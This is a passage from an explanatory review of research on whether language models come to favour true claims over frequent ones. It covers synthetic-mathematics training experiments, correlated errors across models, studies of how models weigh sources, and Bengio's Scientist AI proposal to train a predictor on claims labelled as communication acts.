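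The researchers tested this by dividing the fictional facts into 5,000 areas and varying how closely writers kept to the areas they knew. Accuracy rose as writers kept more closely to those areas, and with enough writers it was almost perfect, even though each writer knew at most 10% of the facts. However, the writers may not have shared any misconceptions, because the program seems to have corrupted each writer's facts separately. The experiment shows that writing within one's expertise helps, but a misconception shared by many writers would be a harder test.

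### One right solution and one wrong one

In the chess and fact experiments, the model does better than its sources only when someone lowers the temperature or writers choose their subjects. Training itself might also favour the truth, by leading a model to give the right answer a higher probability than that answer's share of the text. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov looks for this preference in small models trained from scratch on mathematics.

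The main corpus pairs a correct step-by-step solution with a wrong one for each of 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. In one version, the wrong solution contains a random error. In the other, the errors are coherent, meaning that every wrong solution to a given type of problem follows the same false rule, such as expanding $a(b+c)$ to $ab+c$ instead of $ab+ac$.

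Researchers usually measure a model's preference for truth by checking whether it finds the correct solution more probable than a particular wrong one. This overstates the preference when errors can take many forms. Suppose a corpus gives the correct solution to a problem half the time and otherwise gives one of 12 wrong solutions, and the model can't predict which. If the model matches these frequencies, it gives 50% to the correct solution and about 4% to each wrong one. The correct solution wins every comparison by 12 to 1, although the wrong solutions together are just as probable.

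Krestnikov therefore had a program list every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced, and added up their probabilities:

$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}.$$

A model that matches frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors can take.

| Parameters | Random errors: pairs won by the correct solution | Random errors: correct solution's share | One false rule: correct solution's share |
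|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

With random errors, the largest of these models assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution. That is 9 points above neutral, which is a real preference but much smaller than the 37 points the pairwise comparison suggests. On another corpus, where each problem's text is either right or wrong rather than both, a model of the same size scored 59.4%.

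Small models give some probability to solutions they have never seen, so the smaller models' low shares don't mean that they prefer errors. When Krestnikov trained the smallest size on a related corpus with no errors, the correct solution still got only 64.1%. On the main corpus, then, there is no sign of a preference below 86 million parameters, though on the other corpus it appeared from 12 million.

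With one false rule, the correct solution got about half of the probability at every size. Each problem here has only one possible wrong solution, so the probability given to wrong solutions isn't divided among several. The table covers problems whose two solutions are equally long. Over all problems, the correct solution's share was slightly lower, from 43.5% to 48.8%, because the false solutions tended to be shorter and shorter texts get more probability.

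The models' own answers differed more between the two kinds of error than their probabilities did. Under greedy decoding, the largest model solved 52.8% of 500 test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the false rule. The 12-million-parameter model solved 46.7% and 31.7%, although its probabilities did not favour the truth. This fits the example of Australia's capital, since scattered errors can leave the correct answer as the most probable one without raising its probability.

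### Changing the proportions

Half of the text in those experiments was correct. Krestnikov also gave each problem one correct solution and up to four wrong ones, each with a different random error. With four wrong solutions, a model that matched frequencies would give the correct solution 20% of the time, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1% of the time.

A coherent falsehood doesn't lose probability in this way. When 60% of the text followed the false rule, the smallest model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, in 90% of pairs. These figures measure how often the false solution was more probable, not how much probability it got. A model that matched the frequencies in the text exactly would give the false solution the higher probability in every pair in both cases, so the results show the model following the majority rather than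 favouring falsehood.

The result for coherent errors also held outside mathematics. A program replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in 46% to 49% of pairs. The matching test with random replacements isn't informative, because an average paragraph contains so many replaceable names that nobody can list all the possible errors.

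### Compression and the claims Krestnikov withdrew

The paper's title comes from an idea about why models might favour the truth. Lowering cross-entropy is equivalent to finding a shorter code for the text. A model can store the correct rules once and use them for every problem, but it has to store random errors one by one. A false rule as short as the true one would save just as much space, so compression would not favour either.

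This predicts that more complicated falsehoods lose more probability, and the first version of the paper reported that they did. In one experiment, the corpus drew each wrong solution from several false rules instead of one. Going from one rule to two raised the rate at which the correct solution beat a wrong one in paired comparisons from 47% to 79%. But the correct solution's share of the probability stayed at 48%, and with ten rules it was only 39%. The correct solution won more pairs only because the probability of the false solutions was split among more alternatives.

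The other experiment used a single false rule for multiplication that added a number from a table, and varied the table's length from 1 to 64 entries. As the table grew, the correct solution's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against only the wrong solution in the corpus, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when measured against every solution the table could produce. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claims that preference for the truth grows with the complexity of the falsehood, that models favour the truth at every size, and that they give coherent errors more than half of the probability because false rules are simpler.

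The table with one entry is the exception to the main result. It adds the same number to every first product, which is as coherent as a false rule can be. Yet the largest model assigned 55.6% of the probability to the correct solution, and the smallest assigned 62.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. One possibility is that a model has to work out the true product before it can add the number, so the false answer always takes an extra step.

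Another result suggests that linking a coherent error to other text can make a model less likely to learn it. When the corpus included checks that connected the false solutions to other kinds of problem, the correct solution won 60% to 71% of pairs. If the same happens with facts, a page that names Sydney as Australia's capital would have less influence on the model because it conflicts with embassy addresses in Canberra. But this experiment used only the pairwise measure, so it needs repeating with the better one.

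### Errors that a model can predict

A further experiment kept the same list of about 17 possible wrong answers per problem and changed only how wrong answers were selected from it for the corpus. The models had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters and were tested on problems that were not in their training data. The last row of the table, included for comparison, has only one possible wrong answer per problem.

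| How the corpus chooses the wrong answer | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5% to 56.8% |
| By a rule that uses every number in the problem, which no model learned | 53.2% to 56.1% |
| By the sum of two or three digits (two smaller sizes only) | 47.6% to 49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.1% to 44.7% |
| One false rule for everything | 49.3% to 50.7% |

Even when errors in the training text follow a strict rule, a model can still favour the true answer if the rule is too hard for it to learn. The outcome depends on whether the model can predict the error from the problem. This suggests that the distinction between independent and coherent errors depends partly on the model, and a larger model might find a pattern in mistakes that a smaller one can't predict.

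The shares below 50% are harder to interpret. A model that had fully learned which wrong answer appeared in the corpus, and then matched frequencies, would score 50%. The shortfall could mean that the models favoured the false answers, or just that their arithmetic predictions were less certain. The correct answer was still more probable than the particular wrong answer used in the corpus, with 63.8% of their combined probability in the largest model. The two corpora also contained different problems, so Krestnikov doesn't treat the result as proof of a preference for falsehood.

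All of this comes from one author, and almost all of it from artificial mathematics. Most of the billion-parameter results rest on two training runs each. In a 413-million-parameter model with an older design, the preference for truth over random errors nearly vanished, at 51.2%, so it may depend on the architecture. The finding about coherent errors is more secure, since it held in two designs, on several corpora and from 3.5 million to 3 billion parameters, apart from the one exception. It also needs less explanation, because frequency matching predicts it.

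### Which real errors are independent

Typing slips are among the most independent kinds of error, so two people who mistype a page number will rarely produce the same wrong number. But copying can turn one person's slip into a shared error. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury examined 4,300 citations of a well-known physics paper and found 196 with misprints. There were only 45 distinct misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that most of the writers who made these errors had copied the reference from someone else's list, because two people would make the same one-digit slip in a four-digit page number only about once in 10,000 times.

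Despite the copying, about 95% of the citations were correct, because people copied correct references too. The most common misprint made up less than 2% of the total. Copying becomes dangerous when the first widely copied source is wrong.

People's guesses are not fully independent. The example at the start of this section spread the wrong answers evenly over six cities, but someone who doesn't know a country's capital is likely to name its largest or most famous city. Myths are shared almost by definition, which is why the imitative falsehoods in TruthfulQA have one popular wrong answer each. In the extreme case, a ministry sends a script to hundreds of newspapers, and every copy comes from the same source.

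People can also share an error without copying each other. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters choose between two answers independently, and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that real voters are rarely independent because they rely on the same evidence, concepts and methods, so whatever misleads one tends to mislead the others. A mistake in a standard textbook would reach thousands of students, who might each repeat it in their own words, and removing duplicate documents from a corpus would not catch these repetitions.

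*Odds Law* (2026) quantifies how much shared causes of error weaken a majority vote. If shared causes mislead most voters on a tenth of questions, the majority will get that tenth wrong no matter how many people vote. Even a correlation of 0.1 between voters makes the vote of a thousand people no more stable than that of about ten independent ones. But if the shared causes never push accuracy below half, the majority still converges on the right answer as voters are added, though more slowly than if the voters were independent.

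### Votes among samples and models

Many users try to make answers more reliable by sampling a model several times and taking the most common answer. This avoids the problem with digits described above, since it counts whole answers, but it still finds only the model's most probable answer. If the model has learned one popular error from its training text, taking more samples makes that error more likely to be selected.

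Reasoning before answering has a mixed effect on such votes. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off on five question sets. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one mathematics set, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. But the models were also wrong less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average, so voting was not clearly worse overall.

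Asking several different models doesn't guarantee independent answers either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, where random choice would give 33%. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since test writers include tempting wrong options. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined the few questions on which four models all gave the same wrong answer and found a shared habit behind each genuine case. For example, all four gave a chemical energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram.

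These shared errors can enter later training data, because models now write some of the text on the web. Pages written by many different people might contain many different errors, but pages written by a few similar models would tend to repeat the same ones.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but counting votes wasn't enough to tell which one.

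## Whether models learn which sources to trust

Counting how many pages make each claim gives every page the same weight. Someone who knew that gazetteers are usually right about capitals and travel forums are often wrong could name Canberra as Australia's capital even if most pages said Sydney. To do the same, a language model would have to tell the two kinds of page apart, learn which is more reliable, and give the other less weight when it stores facts. A model can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, it may distinguish sources by inferring what kind of writer produced each page, but use that only to imitate each writer better.

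### Two invented news sources

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can work out from its training text which of two sources is more reliable. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about what each chatbot does. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no source, each matching one outlet or the other. They varied how often these descriptions matched TechNews, fine-tuned GPT-3 on the text, and asked it about the remaining 20 chatbots.

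| Unattributed descriptions that match TechNews | Model's answers that match TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model had seen only the two conflicting descriptions of those 20 chatbots, so it must have applied what it had learned about the outlets from the other 40. When TechNews was right 75% of the time, the model gave TechNews's answer 92% of the time. We would expect this if the model estimated the odds roughly correctly and then usually gave the more likely answer. The 60% in the last row may be due to chance, or GPT-3 may already have associated a technology outlet with better information about chatbots.

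The experiment tested only whether the model could recall a description. Berglund and colleagues got inconclusive results in early attempts to make the model behave in the way the more reliable outlet described.

### Learning more from a trusted tag

A model might also learn less from a source that has been unreliable. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in Pythia 2.8B, using two stages of fine-tuning.

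In the question stage, the model learned about famous people under meaningless aliases. Some of the text was questions and answers, such as one stating that "xyz" was a queen. The rest was definitions, each made up of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "xyz" and Cleopatra. The tags were random strings with no prior meaning to the model. Definitions with one tag always matched the questions and answers about the same alias, and definitions with the other tag never did.

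The definition stage then introduced new aliases through definitions with one tag or the other, without any questions or answers. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the trusted tag. The effect was small but held across 20 repetitions with different tags and aliases. The model had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference lay in how much it used them to answer questions. This is the most direct evidence that a model can discount a source's statements when storing them.

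Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two possible mechanisms. One concerns gradients. A training step on a definition $d$ changes the loss on a related question $q$ by approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell(d)\cdot\nabla\ell(q),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model gets better at predicting the definition but no better at answering the question. The researchers measured these gradients before the definition stage and found that they were already more closely aligned for new definitions with the trusted tag.

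The other proposed mechanism is selective retrieval. The model may store definitions with different tags in different places and learn during the question stage to draw on only one of them. It probably doesn't look up the tag each time it answers, because a linear probe on its activations could not recover which tag had introduced an alias. Neither mechanism fully explains the results. When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the trusted tag. The question stage may therefore have taught it more to distrust one tag than to trust the other, though it did better with the trusted tag when the researchers combined the two stages.

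A tag could also outweigh evidence about a particular definition. In another version, the tags were imperfect guides to reliability. When they were right 95% of the time, the model took up false definitions with the trusted tag more readily than true ones with the distrusted tag, even though the training questions contradicted the false ones.

### Preferences from pretraining

Real pages rarely carry a tag, but their style can serve as one. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether pretrained models prefer some styles over others. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting sets of five biographies for each person, with each set in a different style. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on both sets and checked which version of each fact the model then gave a higher probability.

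The model preferred the newspaper version to the novel version 63.9% of the time and to the social media version 60.7% of the time. It preferred correct spelling to poor spelling 59.5% of the time, and it preferred newspapers and scientific reports about equally. The preference for newspapers over novels remained when the researchers wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, so the model wasn't just favouring the style that matched the test. In the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

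Li and colleagues propose that models prefer the styles whose claims tend to agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they added neutral biographies of other people that supported either the newspaper or the novel version. When the support was evenly divided, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When nine out of ten of these biographies agreed with the novels, the model came to prefer novels. It could also learn to prefer some volumes of an invented newspaper to others, depending on whether the volume number was above or below 1,000.

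This shows that agreement with other text can create such a preference, but not that it did so during the original pretraining, which the researchers couldn't afford to repeat. If trained on real text, a model with these preferences would learn more from a well-edited falsehood than from a careless post that happens to be right. A ministry's scripted article is also written in the style that such a model favours.

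### Putting the web address before the text

Developers could make sources easier to distinguish by labelling them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested a simple version of this with artificial biographies. They measured how many bits of knowledge a model could store per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times in training. A model trained on the biographies alone stored about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were "junk", the model stored about a twentieth as much of the useful knowledge. Adding a special token to the start of every useful text raised this to half of what the model stored without junk.

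Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org and conclude that models can identify knowledge-rich sites on their own. But text counted as useful in their experiment because it repeated its facts often enough for the model to learn them, so a site that repeated the same false story 100 times would also count as useful.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, they placed each document's domain name before its text and computed the loss only on the text. They left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. Without this final phase, the model averaged 50.3% across ten tests that omitted domain names, and 56.7% with it. Standard training scored 55.7% on the same amount of text and needed 50% more to reach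 56.7%.

The benefit seems to come from grouping similar documents, whatever the groups are called, so it doesn't show that the model learned to take Wikipedia more seriously than a joke site. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, the average was still 56.7%. Short topic labels written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6%.

The random strings show that the model didn't need prior information about the names, but they don't rule out learned trust. A model can learn that a random string marks reliable text, as happened in the experiment with aliases. Gao and colleagues leave open whether the model gives priority to useful sources or just organises its training text better, without learning which groups are good.

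Their tests also provide little evidence about truth. The TruthfulQA score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but standard training on the larger amount of text reached 37.8%. In another test, they put a web address before each question. A trivia site's address raised accuracy on common-sense questions from 54.7% to 60.9%, while the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. The drop is too small to mean much with 1,000 questions, and the trivia address may have helped mainly by indicating that the text was a quiz.

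### When labels help and when they hurt

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) reports a larger saving from training on a mix of documents with and without their full web addresses. When tested with five worked examples before each question, a model of 1.5 billion parameters needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. After 100 billion tokens, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8% and the standard one 46.7%. Without worked examples, the advantage almost vanished, with scores of 46.9% and 46.7%. The researchers also tried the method that drops addresses in a final phase. With five examples, it showed no gain over standard training, perhaps because their data, model and tests were different.

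In the same study, labels for a document's educational quality or its broad topic didn't speed up training. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), showed that the quality labels had been too coarse. When the scores were given to one decimal place instead of rounded to three levels, training on 60 billion tokens again matched training on 100 billion. Combining these scores with web addresses brought no further gain. A full address contains more than the identity of the source, since its last part often summarises the page and makes the text easier to predict.

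*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025), a study with artificial grammars, suggests why worked examples matter. The researchers generated each training sequence by choosing one of two rules at each of five levels, which gives 32 possible grammars. For some models, half of the training sequences had labels showing the choices at one, three or all five levels. The researchers then gave the models the beginnings of unlabelled sequences and counted how often the models completed them grammatically.

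| Levels labelled in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| one | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

With a five-token prompt, a probe did little better than guessing at recovering the hidden choices in the models trained with three or five labels. It did much better in the model trained without labels. This is probably because a label identifies the source, so the model gets less practice at inferring it from the text. A longer prompt makes the inference easier, and the model can then use what it learned about each source.

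This is a problem for using source labels to make an assistant more truthful, because people's questions are often short and don't come with a web address. But the collapse to 0% comes from an experiment with a small model and an artificial language, and neither of the studies with real web text found an effect that severe.

### Judging sources while reading

Many assistants now search the web before answering, so they also need to judge sources in the prompt, where the source is usually visible. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting tables about an invented person or thing. They measured how much a model's answer shifted when they attributed each table to an invented source. Eleven of the models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. All of them preferred newspapers with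 higher circulations and social media users with more followers.

These preferences look sensible, though a model that trusts any government agency would also trust the ministry that wrote the article about the dam. Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preferences. Schuster and colleagues found a fine-tuning method that reduced this effect by up to 79.2% while keeping most of the original preferences.

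Signs of credibility seem to have influenced older models even less. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models such as Llama 2 Chat conflicting web passages on controversial questions, without their web addresses. The models were more likely to give the answer a passage supported when it included an added sentence saying it was about the question, but not when it was given scientific references or a more neutral tone.

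In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested whether models use what they have learned about sources. They had GPT-4o imitate particular websites in documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters, and labelled each document with a web address. In the prompts, they told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources. The table gives the models' error rates with a document in the style of 4chan.

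| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only the 4chan post has the answer | 99.5% | 37.3% | 99.2% |
| Choose *Encyclopaedia Britannica* when it contradicts the post | 10.3% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Write a summary from both without using the post | 19.7% | 6.7% | 40.7% |

When asked directly, all the models could identify which sources were better. The two reasoning models in the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, also nearly always chose correctly between contradictory documents. They were much worse at leaving out a claim from an unreliable source when no other document contradicted it. Gemini once wrote in its reasoning that a piece of fan fiction was not a factual source, then included a grant programme in its summary that only the fan fiction mentioned.

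These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the weakness comes partly from pretraining on documents without source labels, and that training with web addresses might help. None of these studies tested that. The models' correct rankings suggest that they have less trouble identifying good sources than using that information.

### Hints from a source that is never right

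*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, October 2026) compares how much models trust a source with how much trust its stated accuracy would justify. The study gave small reasoning models four-option multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "My dog thinks the answer is (C)". In one experiment, the hint came from a predictor with a stated accuracy $r$.

Bayes' rule gives the right response. If C is correct, the predictor names it with probability $r$. If another option is correct, the predictor names C with probability $(1-r)/3$, because it spreads its errors evenly over three wrong options. The hint should therefore multiply the odds of C by the ratio of these two probabilities, which changes the logarithm of the odds by

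$$\log\frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

At 25% accuracy the predictor is guessing, and the formula gives zero. Below 25% the result is negative, and a predictor that is never right rules C out completely.

Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B gave the hinted answer more probability at every declared accuracy tested, including 25% and 0%. Raising the declared accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the log-odds of the hinted answer by 5.89, but it increased them by only 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds by about 0.44 in both models, enough to raise a probability of 25% to 34%. A dog's hint raised them by at least 2, enough to raise the same probability to about 71%.

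A professor's hint that the answer was not C lowered the log-odds of C by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. The models could therefore move away from an answer that the prompt explicitly rejected, but they failed to infer that an answer was wrong when its source had always been wrong.

Guo and colleagues suggest that post-training may reward models for following hints. They trained a very small model of their own and rewarded it equally for following an informative and an uninformative source. It learned to follow both, though it still followed the informative one more. If this also happens in larger models, post-training could hide whatever pretraining taught them about reliability. The main experiments used models with only about two to three billion parameters because each question required hundreds of answers. Larger models may respond differently.

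### Agreement with text or with the world

The training experiments have the same limit as the toy corpora used to study truth encodings, because a reliable source in them is only one that agrees with the rest of the training text. TechNews counted as reliable even though the chatbots it described don't exist. Krasheninnikov and colleagues even reproduced their effect with aliases that stood for arbitrary numbers.

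Outside the laboratory, agreement with other text can be a good guide to accuracy. Take questions with two possible answers. Suppose a source is right a share $a$ of the time, the other text on the subject is right a share $m$ of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$am+(1-a)(1-m)=(1-m)+(2m-1)\,a.$$

If the other text is right more than half the time ($m > 1/2$), more accurate sources agree with it more often. When it is right 90% of the time, a source that is right 95% of the time agrees with it in 86% of cases, and one that is right 70% of the time agrees in 66%. On a subject where the other text is right only 30% of the time, the same two sources agree with it in 32% and 42% of cases, so the less accurate one looks more reliable. Agreement doesn't indicate accuracy at all when a site copies other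 pages, because it then agrees with them however accurate they are.

A model could still do better than the majority by learning to trust a source on one subject and applying that trust to another. If most text agrees with a gazetteer about the capitals of France and Kenya, the model could come to trust the gazetteer over 60 forum posts about Australia's capital. The experiments with TechNews and with writing styles don't test this, because both versions of each disputed fact appeared equally often. The version with imperfect tags comes closer, because the model followed a trusted tag over questions and answers that contradicted it, but the definition with that tag was the false one. In prompts, repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for the more credible one.

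Researchers could test whether a model learns to trust sources that agree with most of the text or sources that agree with the world. They would train it on a corpus where the most repeated claims conflict with indirect evidence, such as embassy addresses. On many questions, one labeled source would repeat the common claims, and another would give the answers that the indirect evidence implies. If the model then favored the second source's answers on new questions, it would have learned to trust a source for fitting the evidence about the world, even when most pages contradicted that source.

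## Marking claims as claims in the training data

Putting a web address in front of a page shows a model where the text came from, but training still rewards the model for predicting the words on the page. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, many of whom work at LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded, propose changing that target as well. The predictor in their proposed system, Scientist AI, would give the probability that a statement is true instead of probabilities for the next token. Their paper also bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, given assumptions about how rare such predictors are. Their argument that the predictor would be accurate is separate from that bound.

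### From sentences to records

The proposal has six steps:

1. A program turns the corpus into statements that are either true or false. "Hello!" is neither, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is one or the other.
2. The program records nearly everything people write as a communication act, which states that a named source wrote certain words in a certain place at a certain time. One example in the paper begins "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025". That record is true even though the claim inside it is false.
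3. A second format, called factual syntax, marks direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements. Scientific theories that people put forward remain communication acts.
4. Hypotheses also use factual syntax, but as latent variables, because the data don't reveal whether they are true. When a source claims $x$, a component called the Explainer must include "$x$ is true" among the possible explanations for the record. It can add others, such as that the writer had something to sell.
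5. The predictor gives each hypothesis a probability. Training moves these probabilities towards the Bayesian posterior $P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n)$, where $P_0$ is the prior, a set of starting probabilities for different causal models of the world, and $D_n$ is the set of $n$ records.
6. Users ask their questions in factual syntax. A question in the other format would only return what a person would be likely to write.

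Contextualization, the paper's term for the rewriting in the first three steps, removes a penalty that ordinary training imposes on true answers. In the example of Australia's capital, a language model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.99 has a high loss on the 60 documents that name Sydney. After the rewriting, each of the 60 records contains only the correct statement that a page named Sydney. The predictor can assign a high probability to those pages naming Sydney and still give Canberra 0.99 in factual syntax.

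In LawZero's overview *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". Each copy would teach the predictor more about the people who write such things, but would not necessarily raise the probability it assigns to the Earth being flat.

### Forty copies of one press release

Suppose a company issues a press release claiming that its herbal tea lowers blood pressure, and forty health sites repeat it. The predictor starts with a 10% probability that the claim is true, or odds of 1 to 9. If a source that investigates the claim itself is twice as likely to make it when it is true as when it is false, then each independent source that makes the claim doubles the odds.

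If the company and the forty sites all investigated separately, the odds double 41 times, to $2^{41}/9$, or about 244 billion to 1. If the sites copied the press release without checking it, their pages add no evidence beyond the release, and the odds are 2 to 9, a probability of 18%.

When the data don't record the copying, the posterior has to average over both explanations. If $c$ is the probability, after reading the pages, that the sites copied one source, then

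$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{pages})\approx c\times\tfrac{2}{11}+(1-c)\times 1.$$

| Probability that the sites copied | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 100%, because the data record it | 18% |
| 95% | 22% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 0% | almost 100% |

An exact posterior could often account for the copying without a record of it, because forty people writing separately would rarely produce the same sentences. This would be harder if each site had reworded the release. Bengio and colleagues require metadata on the source, venue and date, which can show that the release came first but not that the sites relied on it. The Explainer could propose "these sites copied a press release" as a latent statement, but the only latent statement it must include is the truth of the claim itself.

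The predictor also has to learn the factor of two. To learn how reliable company press releases are, it needs some cases in which the data show whether their claims were true.

### What fixes the meaning of "true"

Measurements, program outputs and proofs cover few of the subjects people ask about. For example, nobody can directly observe a politician's intentions. Factual syntax might therefore have no reliable meaning in subjects where the predictor's training data contains only communication acts.

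Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer's obligation gives the predictor practice in every subject, since it must estimate the truth of each claim it reads. They also argue that language connects the subjects, because the same words appear in the hypothesis "the tea lowers blood pressure" and in claims about the tea. One meaning therefore has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and any relevant measurements. They call this semantic anchoring.

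The obligation makes the predictor produce a probability, but not necessarily the right one. Suppose two groups of historians contradict each other on every point. A model in which the first group is right may explain both groups' books exactly as well as one in which the second is right. Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic corpus had the same symmetry. Verified records can break the tie if they concern the same writers. For instance, one group might also date eclipses, which astronomers can check by calculation. The predictor would still have to assume that people who are right about eclipses are also right about treaties.

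Factual syntax could also come to mean "what careful sources accept", which agrees with the truth in almost every case that anyone has verified. Bengio (2025), in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, named a drift in the meaning of the latent variables when asked what might prove hardest. He said he had arguments against it but couldn't completely rule it out. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has inferred about things its developers can't observe.)

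The 2026 paper treats semantic anchoring as an unproven premise and suggests testing it by asking about the same claim in both formats, rewording and translating questions, and using factual syntax for kinds of statement that the predictor has mostly seen as claims. These tests could catch a predictor that fails to distinguish "$x$ is true" from "someone said $x$". A predictor that had instead learned "careful sources accept $x$" might pass them all, because that meaning also survives rewording and translation. Detecting it would require questions that careful sources get wrong.

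The paper's formal result on accuracy doesn't settle the matter either, because it compares the predictor with the posterior, not with the world. With enough computation, the predictor should almost never be highly confident when the posterior is not, for example by giving a statement more than 95% probability when the posterior gives it less than 90%. This follows in a few lines from the paper's assumption that the predictor converges to the posterior, so if the posterior is confidently wrong, a predictor that matches it will be too.

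### Whether the prior favours truth over consensus

The prior is supposed to be neutral about which answers are correct. Bengio and colleagues suggest one that gives more weight to causal models with shorter descriptions. For two models of the world, $W_1$ and $W_2$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(W_1\mid D_n)}{P(W_2\mid D_n)}=\frac{P_0(W_1)}{P_0(W_2)}\times\frac{P(D_n\mid W_1)}{P(D_n\mid W_2)}.$$

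They assume that models containing facts about the world will usually be favored over models without them. People's beliefs generally have causes outside the text, so one fact can explain statements by many writers in many languages. For example, the location of Australia's Parliament explains embassy addresses, flight schedules and memoirs. A model without that fact would have to account for each separately, which would make it longer or a worse fit to the text. This argument works well for facts that leave many kinds of trace.

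A model has less reason to favor the truth when a mistake explains the text equally well. If a true account and a false one make the corpus equally probable, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and their relative weight depends only on the prior. Under a prior that halves an account's weight for every extra bit of description, a true account that is ten bits longer than a false one gets 1/1,024 of the false one's weight. Krestnikov's models gave about half the probability to a false rule that was about as simple as the true one.

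Such a prior therefore favours short explanations, which are often but not always true. Suppose every doctor learned from the same textbook that a treatment works, but no trial has tested it. Doctors might write that it works because it does, or because they are repeating the textbook, so the posterior should leave real doubt about whether it works. That is already better than matching frequencies, which would produce the doctors' answer with near certainty. Bengio and colleagues intend the predictor to treat scientific consensus this way, weighting its claims by how well they fit direct observations.

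The authors make no such promise about values. The pipeline would record "torture is wrong" as something a person said, which philosophers can accept whatever they think about moral truth. If moral claims are true or false, the authors don't guarantee that the predictor will learn which are true.

### Data that somebody has selected

The paper requires that nobody chose the data to steer what the finished predictor does. The authors think such an attack would be difficult, but they leave it out of their analysis. A government could meet this condition and still distort the corpus with propaganda and censorship aimed at human readers.

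In the example of the dam, a ministry's article appears on 300 pages. If the records name the ministry as the source, the pages can count as one piece of evidence in the posterior. Often the records wouldn't name it, because much of the official Chinese wording in CulturaX came from ordinary websites, where the metadata might name a machine manufacturer instead.

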